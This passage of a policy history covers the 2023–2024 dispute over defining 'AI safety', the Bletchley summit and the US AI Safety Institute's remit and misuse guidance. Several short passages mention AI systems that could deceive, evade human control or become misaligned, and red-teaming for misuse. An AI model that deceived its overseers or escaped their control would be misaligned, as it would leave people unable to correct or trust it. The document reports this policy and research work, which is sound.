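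| Partner threatens a woman with deepfakes | Section 4.5 on synthetic content | Produce a report on preventive tools, then guidance; no duty for companies and no penalty for the partner |
| Facial recognition jails an innocent father | Section 7 report on criminal justice; OMB's minimum practices in section 10 | Recommend limits on police use; bind federal agencies but not city police |
| Falsehoods overwhelm the public | Section 4.5 again | Study labelling and detection; no task on disinformation itself |

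Only the facial recognition case came close to a binding rule, and only if a federal agency ran the software. For the cyberattacks and bioweapons she raised first, Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government. His order was therefore closer than her speech to the British ranking of risks, at least in what it could compel. Harris partly answered this point by noting that existing laws on privacy, transparency and consumer protection were enforceable and already applied to AI companies. She also asked Congress for new legislation and announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to work on issues including workers' rights, discrimination and transparency.

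Harris and her staff overstated what the order did about present harms. She told the audience that tech companies "will create new tools" to help consumers recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, but the companies had only pledged this voluntarily in July. The hospital safety programme she cited covered clinical errors, so it would not have helped the man who lost his health plan. The next day a White House official listed action to "prevent" lenders, medical professionals and landlords from using discriminatory algorithms (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*), but the order mostly offered guidance and encouragement on these subjects.

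### The Bletchley Declaration and the reception

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They said that issues including human rights, fairness, accountability, safety, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection needed attention, and called all of them "critically important". Safety is one item in that list, as it was in NIST's list of the qualities of trustworthy AI, so the signatories did not adopt Harris's definition.

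They did leave some room for it. The next paragraph opens with the "particular safety risks" that arise at the frontier, which suggests other safety risks exist elsewhere. Disinformation also appears among the risks that frontier models might amplify.

The bigger difference is in the countries' commitments. They welcomed work on bias and privacy in existing forums, but for frontier risk they set an agenda of building shared scientific evidence and developing risk-based national policies, and promised to support an international research network and meet again in 2024. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, though they also discussed the wider effects on society at some length.

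A reporter at Bletchley asked Harris whether other leaders were coming to accept the full-spectrum definition. She replied that the American voice had been significant and that the administration had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table" (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*). Civil society representatives attended the second of her two sessions. But CSIS analyst Michael Frank wrote that most of the civil society organisations in town had gathered at the British Library because they were not on the guest list, which is hard to reconcile with "equal".

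British officials were gracious about the speech. Sunak told Harris that evening that it had been "incredibly significant". According to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’*, Downing Street dismissed the idea that the speech might overshadow the summit, and a source there was pleased with the "strong cast list". Stickings, in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, paid more attention to the rivalry between the two governments. He quoted a White House official on the aim of reasserting American leadership, and described the new US institute as an imitation of the one Sunak had announced the week before. Sunak gave up little by praising the speech, since the summit's two main topics did not change.

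In the United States, newspapers picked up the redefinition. A White House release, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, lists headlines including the New York Times' "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". Frank thought Harris had arguably expressed the views of the summit's many critics more diplomatically. He considered the underlying question, whether focusing on frontier models undermines work on bias and discrimination, in some ways the summit's most contentious.

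### Problems with the argument

The word "existential" changes meaning between the first step and the second. It initially means that humanity might cease to exist, but in the first three cases it means that something terrible has happened to one person. A man with a deepfake can wreck a woman's life without endangering humanity, so her case fails the test that Harris applied to bioweapons.

Harris was fairly open that she was proposing a new use of the word "existential". She said that present harms "feel" existential, and at Bletchley she told reporters that the definition of an existential threat may differ depending on who is involved. In her sense, almost any severe harm is existential to its victim, including a car crash, so the word no longer distinguishes one kind of harm from another. Her first use of the word, for threats such as bioweapons, is also loose, because a bioweapon that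 killed millions would be a catastrophe but would not end humanity.

The argument is stronger without the word "safety". Governments should act on serious harm from AI, and the four cases are serious harm, so governments should act on them. Hardly anyone in the dispute denied this. The Center for AI Safety had said as much in the press release for its extinction statement, and British officials had written that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation.

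But this version only establishes a duty to act, while Harris's conclusion was about what "AI safety" covers. That conclusion also requires the premise that harms demanding action belong under one heading. Her cases do not establish this premise, because they do not show that investigating wrongful arrests requires the same methods, training or office as checking whether a model could help design a pathogen. Biden had given those jobs to different departments two days earlier.

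Four months after the speech, Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, collected objections to grouping different AI risks under one heading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, said that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that people usually do better to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which is also concerned with extinction, wanted people to name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes.

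Albergotti's own argument was that one agency could not do so many different jobs well. He asked readers to imagine the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also preventing discrimination, retraining people who had lost their jobs and cutting carbon emissions. This is a good argument against a single agency. Harris had not explicitly proposed one, although minutes after giving her definition she announced an institute with "AI Safety" in its name.

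He also reported that someone who attended a March 2024 meeting of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, feared that the broad definition mixed contested subjects such as content moderation with uncontested ones such as bioweapons. Conservatives might then treat all of AI safety as "woke AI". The fear had a recent example, since Google's Gemini model had drawn America's founding fathers as black. Yudkowsky went further and guessed that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the term to end work on extinction. The letter to Sunak is some evidence against this, since its signatories also wrote about managing future risks.

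Harris also faced criticism from people who cared mainly about present harms. Two weeks after the speech, Chen (2023), policy director of the American research institute Data & Society, published *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. He granted that bringing the two camps together under "safe AI" was smart politics, but objected that the word "safety" tends to narrow the remedies. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of how the Truman administration tried to protect black Americans from white mobs by declaring a right to safety from "lawless violence". On Murakawa's reading, this made lawful violence by the state look legitimate and left reformers to argue about police procedure. Chen expected something similar with AI, where activists who wanted to challenge constant surveillance at work, or the taking of personal data, would end up with audits and risk assessments.

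One historical parallel cannot prove that. Still, it fits the parts of Biden's order on present harms quite well.

### Scholars on a joint definition

Academics were arguing for a broad definition before the speech. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach considers a technical system's risks within the wider social systems it belongs to. On this view, testing a model in isolation would miss much of the danger, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, on whom, and who can stop them. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, had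 led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

In Albergotti's article, she defended Harris's definition. She said safety had always included a mixture of issues, going back to academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies. In her account, Britain had tried to narrow the term, and Harris had restated its original meaning. Albergotti wrote instead that a small group worried about catastrophe had used the phrase for most of the previous decade, while people working on bias and surveillance considered themselves a separate field.

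Both histories have some support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, cite an influential 2016 research agenda that defined the subject broadly, as unintended and harmful behaviour in real-world AI systems. They also cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential organisation in the field, which justified its work by the danger that AI systems' incentives would conflict catastrophically with human interests. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems as already covering discrimination, though the Blueprint also has a separate principle on discrimination.

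The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most careful defence of a single definition. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They ask which concept would be best to have, without claiming that everyone already uses the term this way. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what unifies the field and helps reduce harm.

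They compare their definition with two rivals. One confines the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, which treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and recommend ways to reduce them. That definition would exclude much of the work on extinction risk, such as philosophical arguments about why a very capable system might seek resources, or proposals to license large training runs.

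The various kinds of work on preventing extinction use different methods. If a shared aim is enough to group them together, a shared aim might also be enough to group the wider field, including work on bias. This supports Harris against the objection Yudkowsky's side can make, that work on bias and work on extinction use different methods.

Some methods do overlap. A tester can probe the same language model for hate speech and for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. Developers can filter both kinds of material out of the training data. Researchers who study a model's internal workings hope to detect deception that doesn't show in its behaviour, and the same techniques might reveal discrimination that depends on how the system reaches its answers. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also describes significant overlap in the outcomes that the different camps want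 from AI.

Some of Harris's cases overlap with frontier model testing much more than others. Deepfakes and machine-written falsehoods come from generative models, so the people who test frontier models have relevant skills. The health plan algorithm and the facial recognition system could be narrow programs. Testing, monitoring and openness help with these too, but in the general way they help with medicines or aircraft, and an expert in pathogens has little to offer.

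The philosophers also give a practical reason for a joint definition, which is that the boundaries of a field influence which research gets priority and which experts officials listen to. At Bletchley, for example, Britain made frontier safety the subject, and most of the civil society groups in London spent the summit in another building. A different name for the meeting might have changed the guest list, but it might also have made the meeting larger and vaguer, which the British officials wanted to avoid.

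Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that their definition leaves out questions about who holds power legitimately and about justice for people AI has already harmed. The jailed father in Harris's speech would presumably want release and compensation more than a better algorithm, and their definition covers only the algorithm. Chen had a similar gap in mind.

### Whether one concern crowds out the other

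Much of the urgency on both sides came from the belief that attention is scarce. Givens had warned Harris about the danger of distraction in July 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, in a reply to the editors of *Nature*, recounts that they urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. If that worry is right, a definition of safety that includes present harms would help keep attention on them.

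In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

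If extinction headlines distract people, they should lower the ratings for present harms. The effects of those headlines were as follows, where a plus sign means that the ratings of present harms went up:

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause present harms | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 (scale 1 to 5) | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 (scale 1 to 10) | −0.42 (scale 1 to 10) |
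| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 (scale 1 to 5) | +0.07 (scale 1 to 10) | +0.11 (scale 1 to 10) |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after the correction for testing many hypotheses, and it runs against the distraction theory. The −0.42 from May is the only result that supports the theory, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger June study did not reproduce it. As one would expect, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. In the June study, which has the clearest comparison, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely.

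The fear that extinction talk dominates public opinion seems wrong on this evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and threats to jobs and children were the strongest. These results suggest that Harris had good political reasons to talk about an older man's health plan.

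The experiments are less informative about governments. Hoes and Gilardi measured survey answers after people had read a handful of headlines, whereas Givens had been worried about where officials put their effort. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, but an official who spends a day on bioweapons cannot spend it on tenant screening. Hoes stated the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

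*Whose Safety?*, a paper by Silva (2026) with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

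Some of this gap comes from the method. Silva had to put each paper in only one category. He defined safety by misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and ethics by harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so a paper mainly about racial bias would count as ethics almost by definition. The growth of safety research also does not show that ethics research suffered. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so one field could grow quickly without taking anything from the other. The count does show that researchers had not merged the two subjects in the way that Harris, Lazar and Nelson wanted.

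Companies' own rules are better evidence, because they determine when a developer must stop and act. Silva reports that frontier developers' safety frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. The exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Developers can therefore include present harms in a safety framework, though few have.

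## The founding remit of the US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to May 2024

Harris announced the institute minutes after proposing her definition of AI safety. Congress had passed no law to create it and Biden's order does not mention it, so its closest equivalent to a charter was a handful of texts that officials issued on 1 and 2 November 2023. All of them placed the institute within NIST and gave it the task of evaluating AI models, but they differed on whether its remit included discrimination.

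### The founding documents

The White House gave the broadest description. In the fact sheet for Harris's trip, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, officials wrote that the institute would "operationalize" the AI Risk Management Framework. It would produce guidelines, tools and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities", and run evaluations, including red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance for regulators who were considering new rules or enforcement, on subjects that included:

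- authenticating content made by humans;
- watermarking content made by AI;
- finding and reducing harmful algorithmic discrimination;
- ensuring transparency;
- helping people adopt privacy-preserving AI.

This list touches on three of the four cases in Harris's speech: deepfakes, the flood of falsehoods and biased facial recognition. The institute would evaluate dangerous capabilities itself, but on discrimination it would advise regulators, who would decide whether to act. Several of the likeliest regulators were independent agencies, which Biden's order had only encouraged to act. The institute's work would affect an employer with a biased hiring program only if the institute's staff wrote the guidance and a regulator adopted and enforced it.

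The Commerce Department, which would run the institute, described it more narrowly on the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The department did not mention discrimination or privacy. "Known impacts" could include both, so officials could have cited the phrase to justify working on them, but it did not require them to.

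Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took an even narrower view at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), she told delegates that they were there to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She divided these into misuse and the risk that systems might not operate as intended, which was roughly the British agenda. She therefore included a mild version of loss of control, which Harris had left out, but omitted bias, privacy and fraud, which Harris had stressed. She said that the institute's new consortium of outside organisations would advance its "frontier AI safety mission".

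The next day NIST (2023) called for members of that consortium. It presented the institute as a way to support the AI Risk Management Framework, which lists fairness and privacy among the qualities of a trustworthy system. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the framework, said she wanted innovations to benefit everyone "in a safe and equitable way". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, spoke of collaboration with "impacted communities".

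| Text | Systems it concentrates on | Present harms it names |
|---|---|---|
| White House fact sheet, from the American Presidency Project | No limit by type of model | Algorithmic discrimination; problems of privacy, transparency and unlabelled AI content |
| Press release from the U.S. Department of Commerce | "The most advanced AI models" | Unlabelled AI content; otherwise only "known impacts" |
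| Summit remarks by Raimondo | "The most advanced AI" | None, beyond "known risks" |
| Press release from NIST | AI systems in general | Unlabelled AI content; privacy; equity as an aim |

Press releases are weak evidence of policy, since different people write them in a hurry for different audiences. Harris's officials were supporting a speech about present harms, and Raimondo was a guest at a summit about frontier models. Still, only the White House mentioned discrimination, and Raimondo's department, not the White House, would choose the institute's leaders. At its founding, then, the institute had the full-spectrum definition in its publicity and a narrower one in its parent department's instructions.

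### The consortium and its working groups

Outside organisations could influence the institute mainly through the consortium. The Federal Register notice that set it up, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), again stressed "the most advanced AI systems" but asked for expertise in 17 areas, including economic analysis and psychometrics, with "AI Fairness" and "AI Safety" listed separately. NIST would select members on a first come, first served basis, and they had to sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute knowledge, data, models or facilities.

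The notice gave the consortium nine tasks. Most concern testing, red-teaming, secure development and the authentication of digital content. Two refer to privacy-preserving machine learning, and another is to explore "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology", including how people make sense of AI. NIST was recruiting experts in fairness, but none of the tasks mentions discrimination.

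The social task nearly got its own working group. NIST planned a workshop for prospective members on 17 November, and Tabassi and Taylor's slides in *A USAISI Workshop* propose four groups, including one called "Society and Technology". One of the presenters, Reva Schwartz, was NIST's principal investigator for AI bias. The group's proposed work was narrower than its name suggests, covering only standards and putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice. But NIST had dealt with bias in that framework, and the group would have given the study of bias a place in the consortium.

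When NIST launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members, it named red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and the watermarking of synthetic content as subjects for guidelines. By June these were the five working groups, according to Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, a presentation at NIST. They correspond roughly to the November proposal as follows:

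| Proposed in November 2023 | Working groups in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Risk Management for Generative AI |
| Synthetic Content | Synthetic Content |
| Evaluating AI Capabilities | Capability Evaluations; Red-Teaming |
| Society and Technology | – |
| – | Safety and Security |

The most likely reason is Biden's order. Tabassi's slides describe the groups as a way to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of it, and they list what NIST had to deliver by 26 July 2024, including a generative AI companion to the framework, red-teaming guidelines and a guide to secure software development. Each of the five groups corresponds to work for which the order set a deadline. The order gave NIST no task with a deadline on discrimination by private software.

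The consortium's work still included bias, since anyone managing the risks of generative AI under NIST's framework has to consider it. But the group's name limited its scope to generative AI. The programs that score tenants or screen job applicants were mostly of an older kind, and no group was dedicated to them.

### Calls for a broader remit

On 18 March 2024, 21 organisations, some of them members of the consortium, wrote to Raimondo. In the letter, CDT's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), they asked NIST to keep to a view of AI safety that "accounts for the entire range of algorithmic harms". The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Data & Society. Brian Chen, one of the letter's two contacts, had warned in November that the word "safety" would narrow the remedies on offer. He was now trying to broaden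 the word's meaning, presumably because an institute with that name existed and was going to spend public money.

The signatories accepted that novel risks deserved some attention. They described testing a system before release, assessing its impact, continuing to measure it in use and repairing the harm it does as "evergreen" methods. Their main argument was that an agency that learned to apply these methods to biased medical software would be better prepared for an AI system that hijacks critical infrastructure. They asked that the institute's remit cover "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as advanced models.

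This is a good argument for building general skill in evaluation. It is less convincing for the most specialised threats, because practice in auditing benefit claims would not teach anyone to recognise a dangerous answer about pathogens. The signatories also mentioned budget cuts at NIST and conceded that the institute might have to make hard choices about its immediate priorities.

The government's own National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) gave similar advice in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023). It wanted the United States to lead both in testing models and in measuring the "human and societal impacts of AI", with a focus on marginalised communities.

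The committee went further in May 2024, after hearing 15 experts in March. "AI safety is expansive", its members wrote in NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), and they recommended that the institute deal with:

- near-term and long-term risks;
- harms from fairly simple automated decision systems as well as from frontier models;
- technical failures and weaknesses;
- the effects on society of how people use AI.

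The committee's members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia, alongside the directors of Data & Society and the AFL-CIO institute. A quorum approved the text, so the full-spectrum definition had support well beyond campaign groups.

NAIAC also gave a better example than Harris's for treating bias as a safety problem. If a self-driving car fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians, its bias physically endangers them, and even an engineer with the narrowest idea of safety would want to fix it. The example does not cover bias that puts nobody in physical danger, such as a lender's program that unfairly rejects black applicants. For such cases the committee took the sociotechnical approach that Lazar and Nelson had argued for. It also cited a survey that found 86% of evaluations of generative AI examined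 what a system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. This was a reason for a public institute to do the neglected work. However, NAIAC could only advise, and Commerce was already choosing the institute's staff.

### The leadership

On 7 February 2024, NIST announced that Raimondo had chosen Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly was a lawyer on the White House National Economic Council. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credits her with driving the domestic parts of Biden's order, especially on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. So both leaders had worked on the broad side of the administration's policy, Kelly on the order's social provisions and Tabassi on the framework that put fairness on NIST's list.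 Kelly said her first priority would be the tasks the order had assigned to NIST.

NIST announced on 16 April that Raimondo had added five more people. The table lists their backgrounds, taken from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Person | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center; earlier ran OpenAI's language model alignment team |
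| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Social anthropologist; ran research programmes for US defence and intelligence agencies |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer and senior manager at the Commerce Department |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford political scientist who writes on technology and ethics |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's national AI office; worked on the AI Risk Management Framework; consulted for the UN human rights office |

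The institute's leaders had considerable experience with the social effects of technology, but those who knew most about present harms had jobs in outreach and diplomacy, apart from Tabassi, who was generally responsible for technical programmes. Reich would lead contact with civil society, and Latonero would deal with foreign governments. Christiano would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", concentrating on capabilities of national security concern.

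Christiano was well qualified for the testing job. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and became a basic technique for shaping chatbots' behaviour. He had also started one of the first programmes for outsiders to test frontier models, which had since become a separate organisation called METR. He was also well known for his concern about extinction. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, reported that he was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom".

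A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had claimed that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over him. According to the report, they complained that his links to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism, which grew out of it, gives priority to humanity's long-term future. VentureBeat also reported a claim that the appointment had come directly from Raimondo and that officials had rushed it through.

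The sourcing for the reported staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", without naming them or saying whether they worked at NIST. It did not name or count the objectors, and it quoted no letter or email. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but published before hearing from them. It reported threats to resign but no resignations. Ars Technica later called the story "controversial" and described the staff opposition as rumour, tracing it to the same two sources. Some people at NIST may well have been unhappy, but this evidence does not support the word "revolt".

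The only person VentureBeat interviewed on the record was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. He thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's order had required, but he understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive. The agency was known for careful measurement and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

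His explanation does not depend on anybody's philosophy. A measurement laboratory normally starts with something it can observe, and nobody had yet observed an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, so a NIST scientist would have been worried whoever got the job.

### The strategic vision of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, as a second international AI summit opened in Seoul, NIST announced the institute's strategic vision, the first general statement of what it was for since November. The institute based it on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Its three goals were to:

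1. improve the science behind AI safety;
2. work out safe practices, demonstrate them and spread their use;
3. support the organisations and communities working on the subject, and help them coordinate.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the institute's main planned activities under these goals: testing advanced models and systems to assess "potential and emerging risks", writing guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their risks, and carrying out and coordinating technical research. Raimondo also announced a network of similar institutes abroad, building on work with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office.

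The wording on risk is closer to Harris's than anything Commerce published in November. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, wrote in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) that the AI Safety Institute's work covered a "spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The same three items appear in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a notice for a talk Kelly gave that July, so they were probably the AI Safety Institute's standard description of itself.

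The phrase "individual rights" covers discrimination and loss of privacy, and fraud could come under public safety. Disinformation is harder to place, because Harris had described it as damaging democracy, and her definition covered communities and institutions as well as individuals. The institute had therefore adopted most of her definition.

The institute's planned work was narrower. Its tests were to cover advanced models, which leaves out the simple programs that wrongly refuse benefits or loans. In November Commerce had spoken of evaluating emerging risks and addressing "known impacts", but by May its summary of the tests mentioned only "potential and emerging" risks. Its list of activities did not mention discrimination, privacy or fraud. ANSI quoted a hope for "safety evaluations of both the systems and their broader impacts", which might have led to work on such harms, but the institute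 tied no particular test to it.

The principle that safety depends on science was not a reason to start with weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers had for years been measuring whether hiring programs rejected women more often than equally qualified men, while NAIAC had noted in the same month that the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks was still "largely speculative". If the institute had started where measurement was easiest, it would have started with present harms. But there were other reasons for its choice. Hardly anyone in government could test a frontier model for weapons and cyberattack risks, and the institute was tiny, with Congress having offered it no more than $10 million.

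ANSI's summary of the problems the institute meant to tackle begins with "a lack of commonly accepted definitions for AI safety". Vice President Harris had offered a definition in a speech six months earlier. The institute may have meant technical definitions, which testers need in order to compare results, but it evidently did not think her speech had settled the matter.

Kelly was more specific on 11 June, when she presented the institute's plan at the same NIST meeting as Tabassi. In her slides, she promised a new government capability to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". The institute's research would include interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and ways of reducing risk. It would also give guidance on testing, safety and security measures, and detecting synthetic content. Only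 the detection of synthetic content concerned a harm that Harris had described as already happening. The word "initial" left room for other tests later, but the slides gave no date or subject for them.

Reich later described the institute's purpose similarly. In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he recalled that the administration had negotiated with AI companies in 2023 for early access to their new models, "chiefly" to test for national security concerns such as biological and chemical weapons. He had joined only in April 2024, and the published pledges of July 2023 were vaguer about access than he remembered. But as the senior adviser responsible for listening to civil society, he had no obvious reason to play down the social side of the remit.

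The AI Risk Management Framework, which the White House had said the institute would put into practice, belonged to a separate NIST unit, the AI Innovation Lab. Tabassi included the framework in her June presentation about the lab, and Schwartz, the bias researcher from the November workshop, led one of the teams she listed. That October, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024) stated the division explicitly. The lab was responsible for the framework and a programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts, and the institute was responsible for "the risks posed by advanced AI systems".

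NIST as a whole therefore still covered most of the spectrum, which partly answers Albergotti's objection that a single agency could not do so many jobs well. But the AI Safety Institute had "safety" in its name, the attention of the AI companies and the ties with foreign governments. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) reports that participants were still asking the AI Safety Institute to take on harms from current uses of AI, including bias in language models.

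## What the institute and other agencies did in 2024

In the second half of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines for AI developers, signed agreements with two of them and tested a model from each. Most of this work concerned weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers of the most capable models. The institute also addressed a few of the present harms Harris had named in her speech, mainly intimate deepfakes, but it published no test of bias or of how well a model protects privacy.

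### The draft guidance on misuse

The institute published draft guidelines for developers on 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's order. The US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which NIST numbers AI 800-1, is about harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help. The institute named these kinds of misuse:

- developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
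- carrying out cyberattacks;
- deception and obfuscation;
- generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent.

In London, Harris had given the example of a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfakes. The institute called such images a current harm and a novel biological weapon an emerging risk, and it gave developers the same procedure for both. This was the closest it came in 2024 to treating the two ends of Harris's spectrum as a single subject.

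It then excluded "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (stating falsehoods as fact), and referred developers to the Blueprint, the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's new Generative AI Profile for these. The distinction was whether somebody meant to do harm, as an abusive partner does but a company whose software wrongly drops an older man from his health plan usually does not.

There is a practical reason to draw the line there. A developer worried about malicious users has to work out what they want, how they might steal the model and how they would get round its safeguards, and little of that work helps with biased training data. But the line also left out a frontier risk, that a system might escape human control without anybody intending it. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model had included evading human control through "deception or obfuscation", whereas the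 institute's list treated deception and obfuscation as things a malicious person might do with a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long worried about misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but asked for further guidance on accidents and misalignment. Civil society groups had wanted the AI Safety Institute to do more about bias, so people at both ends of the spectrum thought its work too narrow.

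The procedure starts before the model exists, when the developer draws up threat profiles. Each profile combines a capability, a person who might abuse it and the malicious task that person could complete. For an image generator, one profile might describe a vindictive former partner who uses the model's ability to make realistic pictures of real people to create a fake nude photograph. The developer estimates how often people would try this and how much the model would help them compared with other available tools. It also forecasts the planned model's abilities from those of similar models and decides how much risk is unacceptable, weighing the benefits against the danger. Later steps cover theft of the model, testing before release, misuse after release and what to tell the public.

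If software for making fake nudes is already cheap and common, a developer comparing its model with other tools might conclude that the model adds little harm. The same comparison would call for far more care with a model that taught people something about pathogens they could not learn elsewhere. The procedure may therefore lead companies to focus on rare catastrophes, even though the institute listed common abuses beside them.

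The institute admitted that the measurements were poor. A model that does well on a test may still be of little use to an attacker, who could also need equipment and a way to distribute a weapon. Testers cannot always imitate criminals, since making a dangerous substance or a non-consensual intimate image would itself be dangerous or wrong. The institute also wrote that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, which is close to the sociotechnical view Lazar and Nelson had argued for.

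The guidelines were voluntary, and each company would set its own limit on acceptable risk. The institute published a second draft in January 2025 after hearing from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The additions in that draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), include appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The comment period ran until 15 March 2025, so Biden left office with the guidelines still in draft.

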